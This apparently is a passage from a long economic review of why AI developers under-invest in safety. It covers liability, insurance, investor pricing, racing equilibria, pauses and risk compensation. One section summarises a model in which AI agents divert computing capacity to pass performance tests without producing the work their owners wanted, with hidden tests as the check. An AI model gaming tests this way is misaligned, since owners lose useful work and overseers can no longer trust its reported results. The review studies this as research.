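Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage to other people, and a court would make the developer pay for all of it. The baseline risk is 20 percent. A developer with $300 billion in assets could pay in full, so its spending threshold is 0.05, as before. A developer with $25 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $5 billion and its threshold is 0.20.

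At an effectiveness of 0.10, the richer developer cuts the risk to 10 percent, while the poorer one spends nothing. At 0.30 both spend, but the richer one cuts the risk to 3.3 percent and the poorer one only to 13.3 percent. Lawyers call the poorer firm judgment-proof because a court can't make it pay more than it has.

One complication, discussed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is that after a disaster, a judgment-proof firm would lose to its victims any money it hadn't spent on safety. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, each dollar of safety therefore costs the firm only 80 cents, which lowers the poorer developer's threshold from 0.20 to 0.16. With a 1 percent chance, the discount is negligible.

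The owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. If those were worth another $60 billion, the poorer developer would have $85 billion at stake and its threshold would fall to about 0.06. But a startup may fear running out of money more than causing an accident, which would give it a reason to spend even less on safety than its limited assets alone would suggest.

### What insurers could correct

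Insurance can make a judgment-proof firm more careful, but only if the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. Suppose the law requires the developer with $25 billion to buy $20 billion of additional cover for its victims. If the premium depends on the risk, it starts at $4 billion and falls whenever the developer makes its systems safer. The developer then acts as if it had $45 billion at stake. If the premium is the same however careful the firm is, insurance doesn't make the poorer developer more careful, and it makes the richer one less careful because the insurer pays part of its damages.

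| Developer | Insurance | Amount at stake ($ billion) | Spending threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion in assets | none | 100 | 0.05 |
| $300 billion in assets | $20 billion, fixed premium | 80 | 0.06 |
| $25 billion in assets | none | 25 | 0.20 |
| $25 billion in assets | $20 billion, fixed premium | 25 | 0.20 |
| $25 billion in assets | $20 billion, premium follows risk | 45 | 0.11 |

The poorer developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to compensate people it could otherwise pay nothing. There is evidence from other industries that requiring firms to buy insurance can work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for environmental damage, and a study that found compulsory insurance improved outcomes in drilling.

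It tests whether AI developers are judgment-proof by examining which of them could pay a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on finances from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily. Such a claim would probably bankrupt smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors put in more money. These figures are already out of date. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, has since filed to go public.

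The paper concludes from this that the race for market share is a bigger problem for the industry than limited assets. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but $20 billion is a limit on what insurers can pay, not an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost. A disaster costing several trillion dollars would exceed any developer's assets.

Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect a firm, refuse to cover it until it adopts certain precautions, or pay for safety research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, but the paper describes such cooperation as the exception.

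Accurate premiums alone would not end a race, because a careful developer would still fall behind. But an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins. If one insurer covered all the leading developers, its conditions would bind them all, as a common rule would.

The paper predicts that insurers will do the most good where a catastrophe would harm people who are not the developer's customers. Existing policies mostly cover the small accidents that AI causes now, but they exclude warlike acts and critical infrastructure failures, and they cap the payout on each claim. The paper recommends making insurance compulsory for catastrophic risks only, ideally through a specialized insurer owned jointly by developers. A developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance company. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which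 has an interest in the market for such insurance.

Even a well-designed insurance requirement would leave gaps, because a firm can't insure itself against harm it causes deliberately, and no commercial insurer can cover human extinction.

### What investors price

Investors lose money in a disaster, so they may have reason to discipline a dangerous company. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines a related case, in which firms buy computing capacity and give it to AI agents that may divert some of it from useful work. For example, an agent might use the capacity to pass a performance test without producing the software its owner wanted. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely.

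Investors in this model know the probability of disaster and account for it when they value their assets. But each is too small to change that probability, so they ignore how their own investment adds to the danger. As a result, in the basic version of the model, they buy too much AI capacity. In one numerical example, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for society. The last bit of capacity costs 0.200 but is worth only 0.141 to society.

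The risk of disaster may not reduce what investors will pay. A firm's dividends are smaller after a disaster, but people are also poorer then and value each dollar more. With the preferences Pinter assumes, these effects cancel exactly, so the probability of disaster does not affect the value of a dollar of dividends. The exact cancellation depends on those preferences, but the finding that investors buy too much capacity holds for a broader class.

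In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work it hasn't done. If every firm verifies more, agents do more useful work, firms compete harder for employees, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so agents have less reason to do it. Owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification if there were no risk of a shared disaster. With that risk, they could buy too much or too little. But moving a little money from AI capacity to verification makes people better off, because it reduces the danger without reducing useful output.

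The case for less investment is weaker when the economy has more than one industry. If makers of consumer devices expand and software becomes relatively scarce, software prices rise and the agents in software firms have more reason to do useful work. Pinter tried 27 combinations of assumptions about what the agents value. In 25 of them, a small expansion of the industry corresponding to devices made people better off, although it reduced total diverted capacity in only 14. A tax on AI capacity could therefore do harm if it fell on the wrong industry.

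## How equilibrium risk behaves when safety measures are weak

Customers, courts, insurers and investors all reward some safety work, but they give a firm little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. If the measures it could buy are also weak, a short argument suggests that competing firms will do nothing:

1. Safety measures remove too little risk to repay any firm that buys them.
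2. Firms gain nothing else by being safe.
3. Firms keep building anyway.
4. Therefore no firm spends on safety, and the risk stays as high as it would be if safety measures did not exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise holds only under certain conditions. The argument also assumes that firms build the same systems regardless of their safety measures. If better measures lead firms to build more dangerous systems, the risk can stay high even when they spend heavily on safety.

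### How weak is too weak

Whether a safety measure is weak depends on its cost and on what the firm could lose. A firm without rivals that has $100 billion at stake and a baseline risk of 20 percent will spend nothing on a measure unless its effectiveness exceeds 0.05 per billion dollars. If the baseline risk is 80 percent, the firm's expected loss is four times as large and the threshold falls to 0.0125. A measure with an effectiveness of 0.02 is therefore worth buying at the higher risk but not at the lower one. Tripling the stake to $300 billion would divide either threshold by three.

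So it is hard to believe both that AI is extremely dangerous to the firm building it and that a modest precaution isn't worth that firm's money. The argument for zero spending needs something more, and an equally dangerous rival can supply it. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of ruining both firms, a firm's own precautions matter only in the other 20 percent of cases. When the rival spends nothing, the threshold is

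1/(V · p0 · (1 − p0))

which is 0.0625 at a baseline risk of 80 percent. It is also 0.0625 at a baseline of 20 percent, because 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8 are the same. The threshold is lowest, at 0.04, when the baseline risk is 50 percent, and it rises to 0.21 at 95 percent. More danger therefore encourages spending only up to a point. After that, each firm's main problem is that its rival will probably destroy it anyway.

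### Two firms that can each ruin both

Suppose firms A and B each have $100 billion at stake and an independent 80 percent baseline risk of disaster, and a disaster at either firm ruins both. If neither spends anything on safety, the chance that both avoid a disaster is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so the joint risk is 96 percent.

Below an effectiveness of 0.04, the only equilibrium is for neither firm to spend on safety. At 0.03, for example, a firm without rivals would spend enough to cut its risk from 80 to 33 percent. But if B did that, A's best reply would be to cut its own risk only to 50 percent, because B might still ruin it. B's best reply would then be to cut its risk only to 67 percent, and A's best reply to that would be to spend nothing, which leaves B no reason to spend either.

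Both firms lose from this. With an enforceable agreement, each would spend about $44 billion on safety, and the joint risk would fall to 38 percent. Each firm's expected value after safety spending would then be about $18 billion instead of $4 billion.

Between 0.04 and 0.0625, there is a safer equilibrium as well as the one without spending. Above 0.0625, only the safer one remains.

| Effectiveness (per $1 billion) | Joint risk if firms spend nothing | Joint risk in the safer equilibrium | Each firm's spending in the safer equilibrium ($ billion) |
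|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | none exists | – |
| 0.03 | 96% | none exists | – |
| 0.045 | 96% | 56% | 19.5 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 48% | 21.3 |
| 0.06 | 96% | 38% | 22.2 |
| 0.07 | not an equilibrium | 32% | 21.9 |
| 0.10 | not an equilibrium | 21% | 19.6 |

Raising the effectiveness of safety measures from 0.01 to 0.03 does not change the joint risk. Raising it to 0.06 may not change the risk either if the firms are used to not spending on safety. A further increase to 0.07 then cuts the joint risk from 96 to 32 percent. Someone who judged safety research only by its effect on current risk could see no benefit for years and cancel the research just before it started to work.

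### Why expectations decide between the two outcomes

At an effectiveness of 0.05, the first billion dollars A spends is worth $0.8 billion to it if B spends nothing. If B has cut its own risk to 28 percent, as in the safer equilibrium, the same billion is worth $2.9 billion. Each firm should therefore spend if it expects the other to, and not otherwise. In the safer equilibrium each firm has an expected value of $31 billion after paying for safety, compared with $4 billion if neither spends, but neither firm can reach that equilibrium by changing only its own spending.

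A fairly small difference in what the firms expect of each other can decide whether they end up spending $21 billion each or nothing. If A expects B's risk to be 70 percent, A's best reply is to cut its own risk to 67 percent. B's best reply to that is 60 percent, followed by 50, 40, 33 and 30 percent, and the sequence settles at 28 percent each. But if A expects B's risk to be 75 percent or more, A spends nothing, and the sequence ends at 80 percent each. The dividing line is a risk of about 72 percent, which a firm reaches by spending $2 billion.

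A small mandatory budget could therefore lead to much more safety spending here. If a regulator made each firm spend $3 billion, both would voluntarily increase their spending to $21 billion. At an effectiveness of 0.03, each firm would spend only the required $3 billion under the same rule, and the joint risk would fall only to 93 percent. High standards for both companies help for a similar reason in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

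Heal and Kunreuther analyze the same situation when protection is all-or-nothing. Suppose each firm can pay to remove its own 80 percent risk completely. This protection is worth $80 billion to a firm if its rival is safe and $16 billion if its rival is not. At any price between those two figures, either both firms buy protection or neither does. If the baseline risk is 20 percent instead, the range shrinks to $16–20 billion. Heal and Kunreuther point out that this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not investing whatever the other does. Kunreuther and Heal find that identical firms have these two equilibria across a wide range of costs and risks.

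The conditions are narrower when firms can vary their spending continuously. Two firms can have both outcomes only if each firm's baseline risk is above 50 percent. With N firms, the threshold is 1/N, so it is much lower in a crowded industry. Ten firms with baseline risks of 20 percent each would have two possible outcomes when effectiveness is between about 0.26 and 0.37.

Jensen and colleagues rarely found more than one equilibrium in their numerical model. The exceptions mostly involved payoffs that jump suddenly, which can happen at extreme parameter values where firms might prefer to produce nothing. The case of two firms with an 80 percent risk each is also extreme. The result depends, too, on the firms' risks being independent. If the firms shared all their safety work, each would have less reason to spend when the other spent more, and identical firms could not be stuck at zero safety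 spending while a safer equilibrium existed.

### Other rewards for safety, and the option to stop

The premise that firms gain nothing else from safety is false for at least some safety work, such as reducing the costly everyday mistakes in Tsoy's model. Even small rewards can change the outcome if a measure is already nearly worth buying.

At an effectiveness of 0.05, a firm recovers $0.8 billion of the first $1 billion it spends on safety, even if its rival spends nothing. If customers or the government added slightly more than 20 cents for every dollar spent on safety, both firms would start spending and the joint risk would fall from 96 percent to about 36 percent. At an effectiveness of 0.01, a firm recovers only $0.16 billion of the first $1 billion, so customers or the government would have to add more than 84 cents per dollar.

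Both calculations assume that the rewarded work also prevents catastrophes, but some of it, such as correcting a chatbot's refund rules, may not. A regulator could encourage preventive work directly, through audits and fines or through subsidies. Tsoy finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety without public funds but reduce firms' profits from using language models, which might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits but use public money.

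Firms do in fact take some precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The assumption that firms keep building is also uncertain. A firm that expects to keep only $4 billion of a $100 billion stake has reason to consider stopping. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that firms in a fragmented industry may still race. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger favors slower development, and two evenly matched firms may pause if their capabilities are not too far beyond what is safe.

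### From safer cars to risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The best-known example is driving. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and several other safety features mandatory in cars in the mid to late 1960s. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975. The result he reported most confidently, which opens the Fraser Institute's chapter *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate."

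Peltzman's explanation was that drivers have a demand for risk and drove more dangerously when they were protected from the worst consequences of a crash. In his account, additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) contrasts this with several studies that found substantially fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

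Later estimates also disagree with Peltzman about the size of the effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting behavior. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but it was much smaller than the safety devices' direct benefit. Most tests have found at least some offset, according to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, but they relied on aggregate figures, which can't show directly how individual drivers changed their behavior. For ordinary driving, this evidence seems to best support a partial offset.

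Racing drivers may respond to safety changes more strongly than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers reacted most to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them. Racing is the closer comparison for competing AI developers because driving a little faster may win a race, while it saves a commuter only a minute or two. However, a decade of one sport is weak evidence about any other industry.

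### Why a single lab might give back all the added safety

Risk compensation doesn't need a rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models one lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Call its capability C and the amount of safety work S. In the main version of *Notes on risk compensation*, the probability of survival is exp(−C/S), and the lab maximizes

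exp(−C/S) · (C + u)

where u is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − u, or zero if that is negative.

If the lab thinks life without AI would be as bad as the catastrophe, u is zero and the lab always sets capability C equal to safety work S. The chance of survival is exp(−1), or 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does, because doubling the safety work doubles the capability the lab deploys. If u is positive, which is presumably more common, safety work makes survival less likely, because it leads a lab that would otherwise have deployed nothing to deploy something dangerous.

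This extreme result depends on the lab always being able to gain by building something more capable. The table sets u at 1 and caps capability at 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

Aviation may have followed a similar path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements led more people to fly, which increased the number of crashes. Once passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

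The size of the offset therefore depends on how much the lab is holding back for fear of a disaster. In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that developers were showing little restraint and so had little to give up. The essay's author largely agreed, but expected this to change when systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The offset could also be delayed, because a lab may take months or years to respond to a safety discovery, and until then the discovery reduces risk with no offset.

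Safety work gives a lab less reason to take extra risks when it improves a system the lab was going to deploy anyway than when it makes a more dangerous system just safe enough to release. A measure that looks more effective than it is can be especially harmful, because the lab responds to the safety it thinks it has. Testing that reveals unsuspected dangers instead gives the lab reason to be more cautious.

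### Spending safety knowledge on performance

Competing with a rival gives a firm another reason to take more risk. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always make AI systems safer. In their model, a firm can build a more capable system if it accepts more risk. A breakthrough lets every firm achieve the same performance more safely, but each firm can also use it to gain performance at its old level of risk.

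Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, describes a hypothetical case in which this goes wrong. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, meaning to make them act on human values, and share it with every company and government. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because competition has pushed firms to trade all the added safety for better performance.

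A simplified contest shows how higher performance can completely offset a gain in safety knowledge. Two firms compete for a prize, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability y/s, where y is the system's performance and s is the safety knowledge both firms share. If s doubles, a firm can double its performance without raising that probability.

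In equilibrium, both firms accept a 33 percent risk, whatever the value of s. When knowledge improves and both firms raise performance by the same proportion, their odds of winning don't change, so each faces the same trade-off between risk and odds and makes the same choice. Raising the contest's decisiveness from 1 to 3 increases the risk to 60 percent, again whatever the firms know about safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that more decisive races between states are usually more dangerous.

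Now suppose neither firm can raise performance above 100, because going further is too expensive. Modeling Cooperation calls this a performance boundary. The table also shows what happens if the contest depends on the *difference* in performance, so that a 10-point lead multiplies a firm's odds of winning by about 1.2.

| Safety knowledge (s) | Performance, ratio contest | Risk, ratio contest | Performance, difference contest | Risk, difference contest |
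|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 33% | 50 | 33% |
| 200 | 67 | 33% | 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 100 | 33% | 100 | 33% |
| 600 | 100 | 17% | 100 | 17% |

In the ratio contest, the risk begins to fall only after safety knowledge doubles from 150 to 300. By then, both firms have reached the boundary and can't trade any more safety for performance. Beyond that point, doubling safety knowledge halves the risk.

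In the difference contest, risk at first rises with safety knowledge. A 10-point lead in performance is worth the same whether both systems are weak or powerful, but it adds less risk as safety knowledge improves, so the firms keep increasing performance. Modeling Cooperation also finds that a safety improvement can raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and the contest takes a particular mathematical form. It considers both assumptions quite restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice.

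Safety research may help most when firms are reckless. A reckless firm is already building the most capable system it can, so all of the added safety reduces risk. A moderately careful firm has been holding back and can respond to a small improvement by holding back less. Only a large improvement is certain to reduce its risk. Safety research could also raise the limit on what firms can build by helping them find new ways to improve performance. Reckless firms would then offset some of the safety benefit by building more capable systems, though probably less of it than if they had started far below the limit.

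The offset is only partial if firms buy safety and performance separately. *Safety and performance with competing managers* models firms that compete on performance, any of which can cause a disaster. When safety becomes cheaper to produce, the firms buy more of both, so the risk still falls. When performance becomes cheaper, they put none of the savings into safety. A firm that spent its savings on safety would protect its rival as much as itself and fall behind, because the rival would spend its savings on performance.

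### Gan's race with better and worse safety research

Gan calculates how large the offset might be among the three labs introduced earlier, which race through an 18-month takeoff. Gan changes the safety yield, which is the amount of safety knowledge that a month of research adds, and lets the labs choose a new share of compute for capability research. Safety research stays at 5 percent, and the contest remains as decisive as in the baseline.

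| Safety yield (baseline = 1) | Risk if capability research stays at 50% | Research share the labs choose | Risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same research share, risk would fall by 12 percentage points. But the labs speed up, so it falls by only 9. Across the three higher safety research yields, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

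The labs also race faster when safety research becomes less productive. If they learn little about safety from a month of research, they gain little by waiting, and at three quarters of the baseline yield they put as much compute into capability research as the model allows. Further delay also removes less danger at high yields, because safety research has already removed most of it. For labs racing at 50 percent, the benefit of an extra month is close to its peak at the baseline yield.

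At half the baseline yield, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same research share, so the model gives no prediction for the case where safety research is weakest. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a rule covering all three would not slow them down.

Gan also considers what happens if every lab has to put more of its compute into safety.

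| Safety share of compute | Research share the labs choose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% |

Putting five times as much compute into safety makes the labs learn only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of their baseline learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. With a 25 percent safety share, the risk stays at 54 percent because the race is faster. Interpolating between the yields in the earlier table suggests that it would fall to about 46 percent if capability research stayed at half of all compute.

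The labs probably speed up too easily in these calculations, because their payoffs in Gan's model leave out what customers pay them along the way. They have no compute left for customers when they put 25 percent into safety and 75 percent into capability research, or when they reach the 95 percent limit in the first table. A real lab would lose revenue by moving compute away from customers, so it would have more reason to stop sooner.

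Gan applies the results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, audits that led to more or better safety research would lower the risk, but the labs would offset part of that reduction by racing faster. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

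All these figures are calibrated illustrations, not estimates of what real labs will do. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The direction of the offset is more credible than its size, but even the direction could change in a model that included revenue from customers.

The table brings together the two-firm example, Gan's calculations and the simplified contest.

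| Regime | When it occurs | What better safety measures do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | Measures are too weak for spending to be an equilibrium | Nothing until effectiveness reaches the level where a safer equilibrium appears | Two firms with an 80% baseline risk each stay at a joint risk of 96% below an effectiveness of 0.04 |
| Coexisting outcomes | Spending repays a firm only if its rival also spends | Nothing if each firm expects the other not to spend; otherwise the risk falls | At an effectiveness of 0.05, the joint risk is either 96% or 48% |
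| Partial offset | Firms respond to better safety by building faster or more capable systems | Reduce the risk by less than they would if firms did not respond | A 25% higher safety yield cuts the risk from 75% to 66% instead of 63% |
| Reliable reduction | Firms use the measures and cannot gain more performance by taking more risk | Reduce the risk by the full amount | At the performance boundary, doubling safety knowledge cuts the risk from 33% to 17% |

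## Slowing or stopping when spending cannot buy enough safety

A firm that can't buy much safety can still develop or release its systems more slowly. It loses growth and market position by doing so, even if slowing down requires no safety budget. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

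In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two such firms go before they stop. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. It then keeps earning from what it has built, although a rival that continues will erode those profits. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk of one at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology. The risk disappears once both have stopped. Neither firm can buy any safety, so this is the extreme case of weak measures.

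### When further development stops paying

A firm in this model compares the proportional growth in its profits with the chance of disaster. If another year of development would raise all its future profits by 10 percent and carry a 6 percent chance of disaster, it continues. If the chance were 12 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stopped too. The size of those profits doesn't matter, because the gain and the loss are both proportions of them. A firm that would never pay for a weak safety measure may therefore still want to stop.

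How much a firm gains from continuing depends on its rival, so there is a lower and an upper bound on how far the technology goes. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had developed nothing. The upper bound is where a firm that is level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would advance no further. This is the most optimistic belief a firm can hold about its rival, so if it wouldn't gain from continuing even then, it wouldn't gain under any other belief.

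The upper bound holds because each firm can see what the other does. If firm A stops there, firm B knows that A's technology won't advance any further, so B stops as well. A can foresee this, so it is willing to stop first.

In one example, a firm's profit is its share of a prize that grows with its own technology. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a prize that grows at 0.3 per unit of time and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and rises at a rate of 0.4.

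| How strongly market share depends on a lead | Lower bound (units of time) | Upper bound | Chance of disaster by the lower bound | Chance by the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 31% | 98% |

In the middle row, both firms reach the upper bound in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot. Firms that observe each other perfectly will eventually stop, but a disaster may well happen first.

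### Late news and distrust

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the first firm to stop loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

The delay may have to be very long. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which, if time is measured in years, the hazard is 1 per year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, while stopping together is worth 10 years. Because stopping together is worth so much more, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. At a hazard just above 0.5 per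 year, the lowest at which these firms want to stop together, the threshold is five years.

The problem is smaller when news travels faster. Each firm would prefer to stop second, so both may wait past the upper bound. Once news travels fast enough, the possible overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If news takes three years on average, two willing firms can still agree to stop on the same day, although racing forever is also an equilibrium. If news takes one year, they always race until disaster. If it takes six months, one firm can stop first and the other will follow.

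Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can therefore make things worse, up to a point. A firm that has agreed to stop can cheat by continuing until it has proof that its rival stopped, and it loses little by doing so when proof arrives quickly. But faster news also shortens the time a firm is exposed after stopping first, and once news is fast enough, this benefit outweighs the harm.

A firm that sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop has very little trust in it. If each firm put that chance at 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever would be at most 10 percent with a three-year delay and under 1 percent with a six-month delay. But if one firm is unwilling to stop, its rival can't prevent the disaster by stopping.

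### When safety is catching up

Firms can also slow down while safety research catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can choose any speed up to a maximum, pause, and resume later. The safe level of capability rises steadily as research and institutions improve, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Keeping level with this threshold is called pacing, and firms that do it face no danger.

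Suppose at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 6 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 3 percent. Safety improves half as fast as the firms can develop. If both race instead of pacing themselves to match safety, each firm's profit grows 1.5 percentage points faster, because its own extra progress adds 3 points and its rival's takes away 1.5. When the hazard above the threshold is less than 1.5 percent a year, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, so pacing can't last.

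At a higher hazard, both firms would rather pace. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up the full 3 points by slowing down, so it keeps racing unless the hazard exceeds 3 percent. Between 1.5 and 3 percent, there are two equilibria, one where both firms race and one where both pace.

| Speed of safety progress, relative to full-speed development | Only racing is an equilibrium below | Racing is not an equilibrium above | Outcome at a hazard of 2% a year |
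|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 4.8% | racing |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.0% | either |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.6% | pacing |

Slow safety progress favors racing because firms that wait for safety give up more growth, while a high hazard favors pacing because firms that don't wait are more likely to lose everything. Weak safety measures could mean slow progress, a high hazard, or both. If safety progress fell from half of full speed to a fifth and the hazard stayed at 2 percent, the firms would race. But if the same setback also raised the hazard to 5 percent, racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

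Firms already past the threshold have less reason to pause, because their existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. If safety progresses at half speed and the discount rate is 10 percent, two equally advanced firms facing a 2 percent hazard would pause only if safety could catch up within about 1.8 years. At a 3 percent hazard, they would wait up to 4.4 years. If catching up would take longer, they race.

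The assumption that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do may overstate the benefit of pausing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a common argument for racing, that alignment research needs the most capable models, both as subjects to study and as assistants. If so, a pause would also slow safety research, and a firm would gain less by waiting.

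Secrecy makes pacing harder too. A firm may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, and its rival can't respond to progress it doesn't know about. In the example with half-speed safety progress and a 2 percent hazard, pacing still works if models stay hidden for up to 4.6 years. At a 1.6 percent hazard, just above the minimum for pacing, ten months of secrecy prevents it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, track their internal progress.

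### When the cost of ruin cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes to a much bleaker conclusion, that a worse disaster does nothing to slow a race. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

πV − (1 − π)D − I for deploying first

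−(1 − π)D for waiting while the rival deploys

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether or not a player deploys, so it cancels out, and the player deploys if πV exceeds I. If π is one half, I is 10 and D is 100, each player deploys once AGI is worth more than 20, but deploying has a negative expected value until AGI is worth 120. The paper calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region. If D were 1,000, the region would run from 20 to 1,020.

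The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 120, and this figure would rise if war did more harm.

The cancellation requires a player to face the same risk of ruin whether it deploys or waits. This is true only if the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. We can test how much the certainty matters by letting the rival deploy with probability z when the player waits, and giving the player nothing if neither deploys. The player then deploys when V exceeds

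(I + (1 − z)(1 − π)D)/π

| Chance that the rival deploys if the player waits | Player deploys above, if D is 100 | Player deploys above, if D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

Even a 10 percent chance that the rival holds back makes the cost of disaster matter to the decision again, and the effect is greater when the disaster is worse. The table probably understates the case for waiting, since a player whose rival holds back could still deploy later. The thresholds in the first two rows rise by the same amounts, from 20 to 30 and 120, if the rival is certain to deploy but a disaster costs the player that waited 10 percent less than the one that deployed.

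Differences in safety can make a player more or less willing to deploy. If the player's system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and the rival's has a 55 percent chance, the thresholds are again 30 and 120. If the rival's chance is 45 percent, the first threshold falls to 10 and the second falls below zero, so the player would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep the rival from deploying first. The paper calls this extra motive the saviour premium. It arises whenever a player *believes* its own system is safer, and both players may believe this at the same time.

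Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about governments, accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible, and argue that a country can influence what its opponent does. The suicide-region paper assumes a race is already under way. It acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

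A disaster also ruins both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, but there the firms may stop because of the danger, since one firm's decision to stop can lead the other to stop. The severity of ruin therefore matters to a firm's decision if the firm can affect what its rival does, or if the rival might hold back anyway.

Monitoring could help with both. The suicide-region paper argues that a player who knows its rival can't deploy for a long time has no need to hurry and, in the first example, would wait until AGI was worth 120. But the same information could set off a sprint as the rival gets closer to deploying. Sharing the prize would reduce the reason to sprint. If D is 100, guaranteeing the loser about 45 percent of the prize would make both players wait as long as a planner who counted both players' losses.

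### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

A firm can also delay release to learn whether its system is safe. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm that tests first may lose market share to one that releases early.

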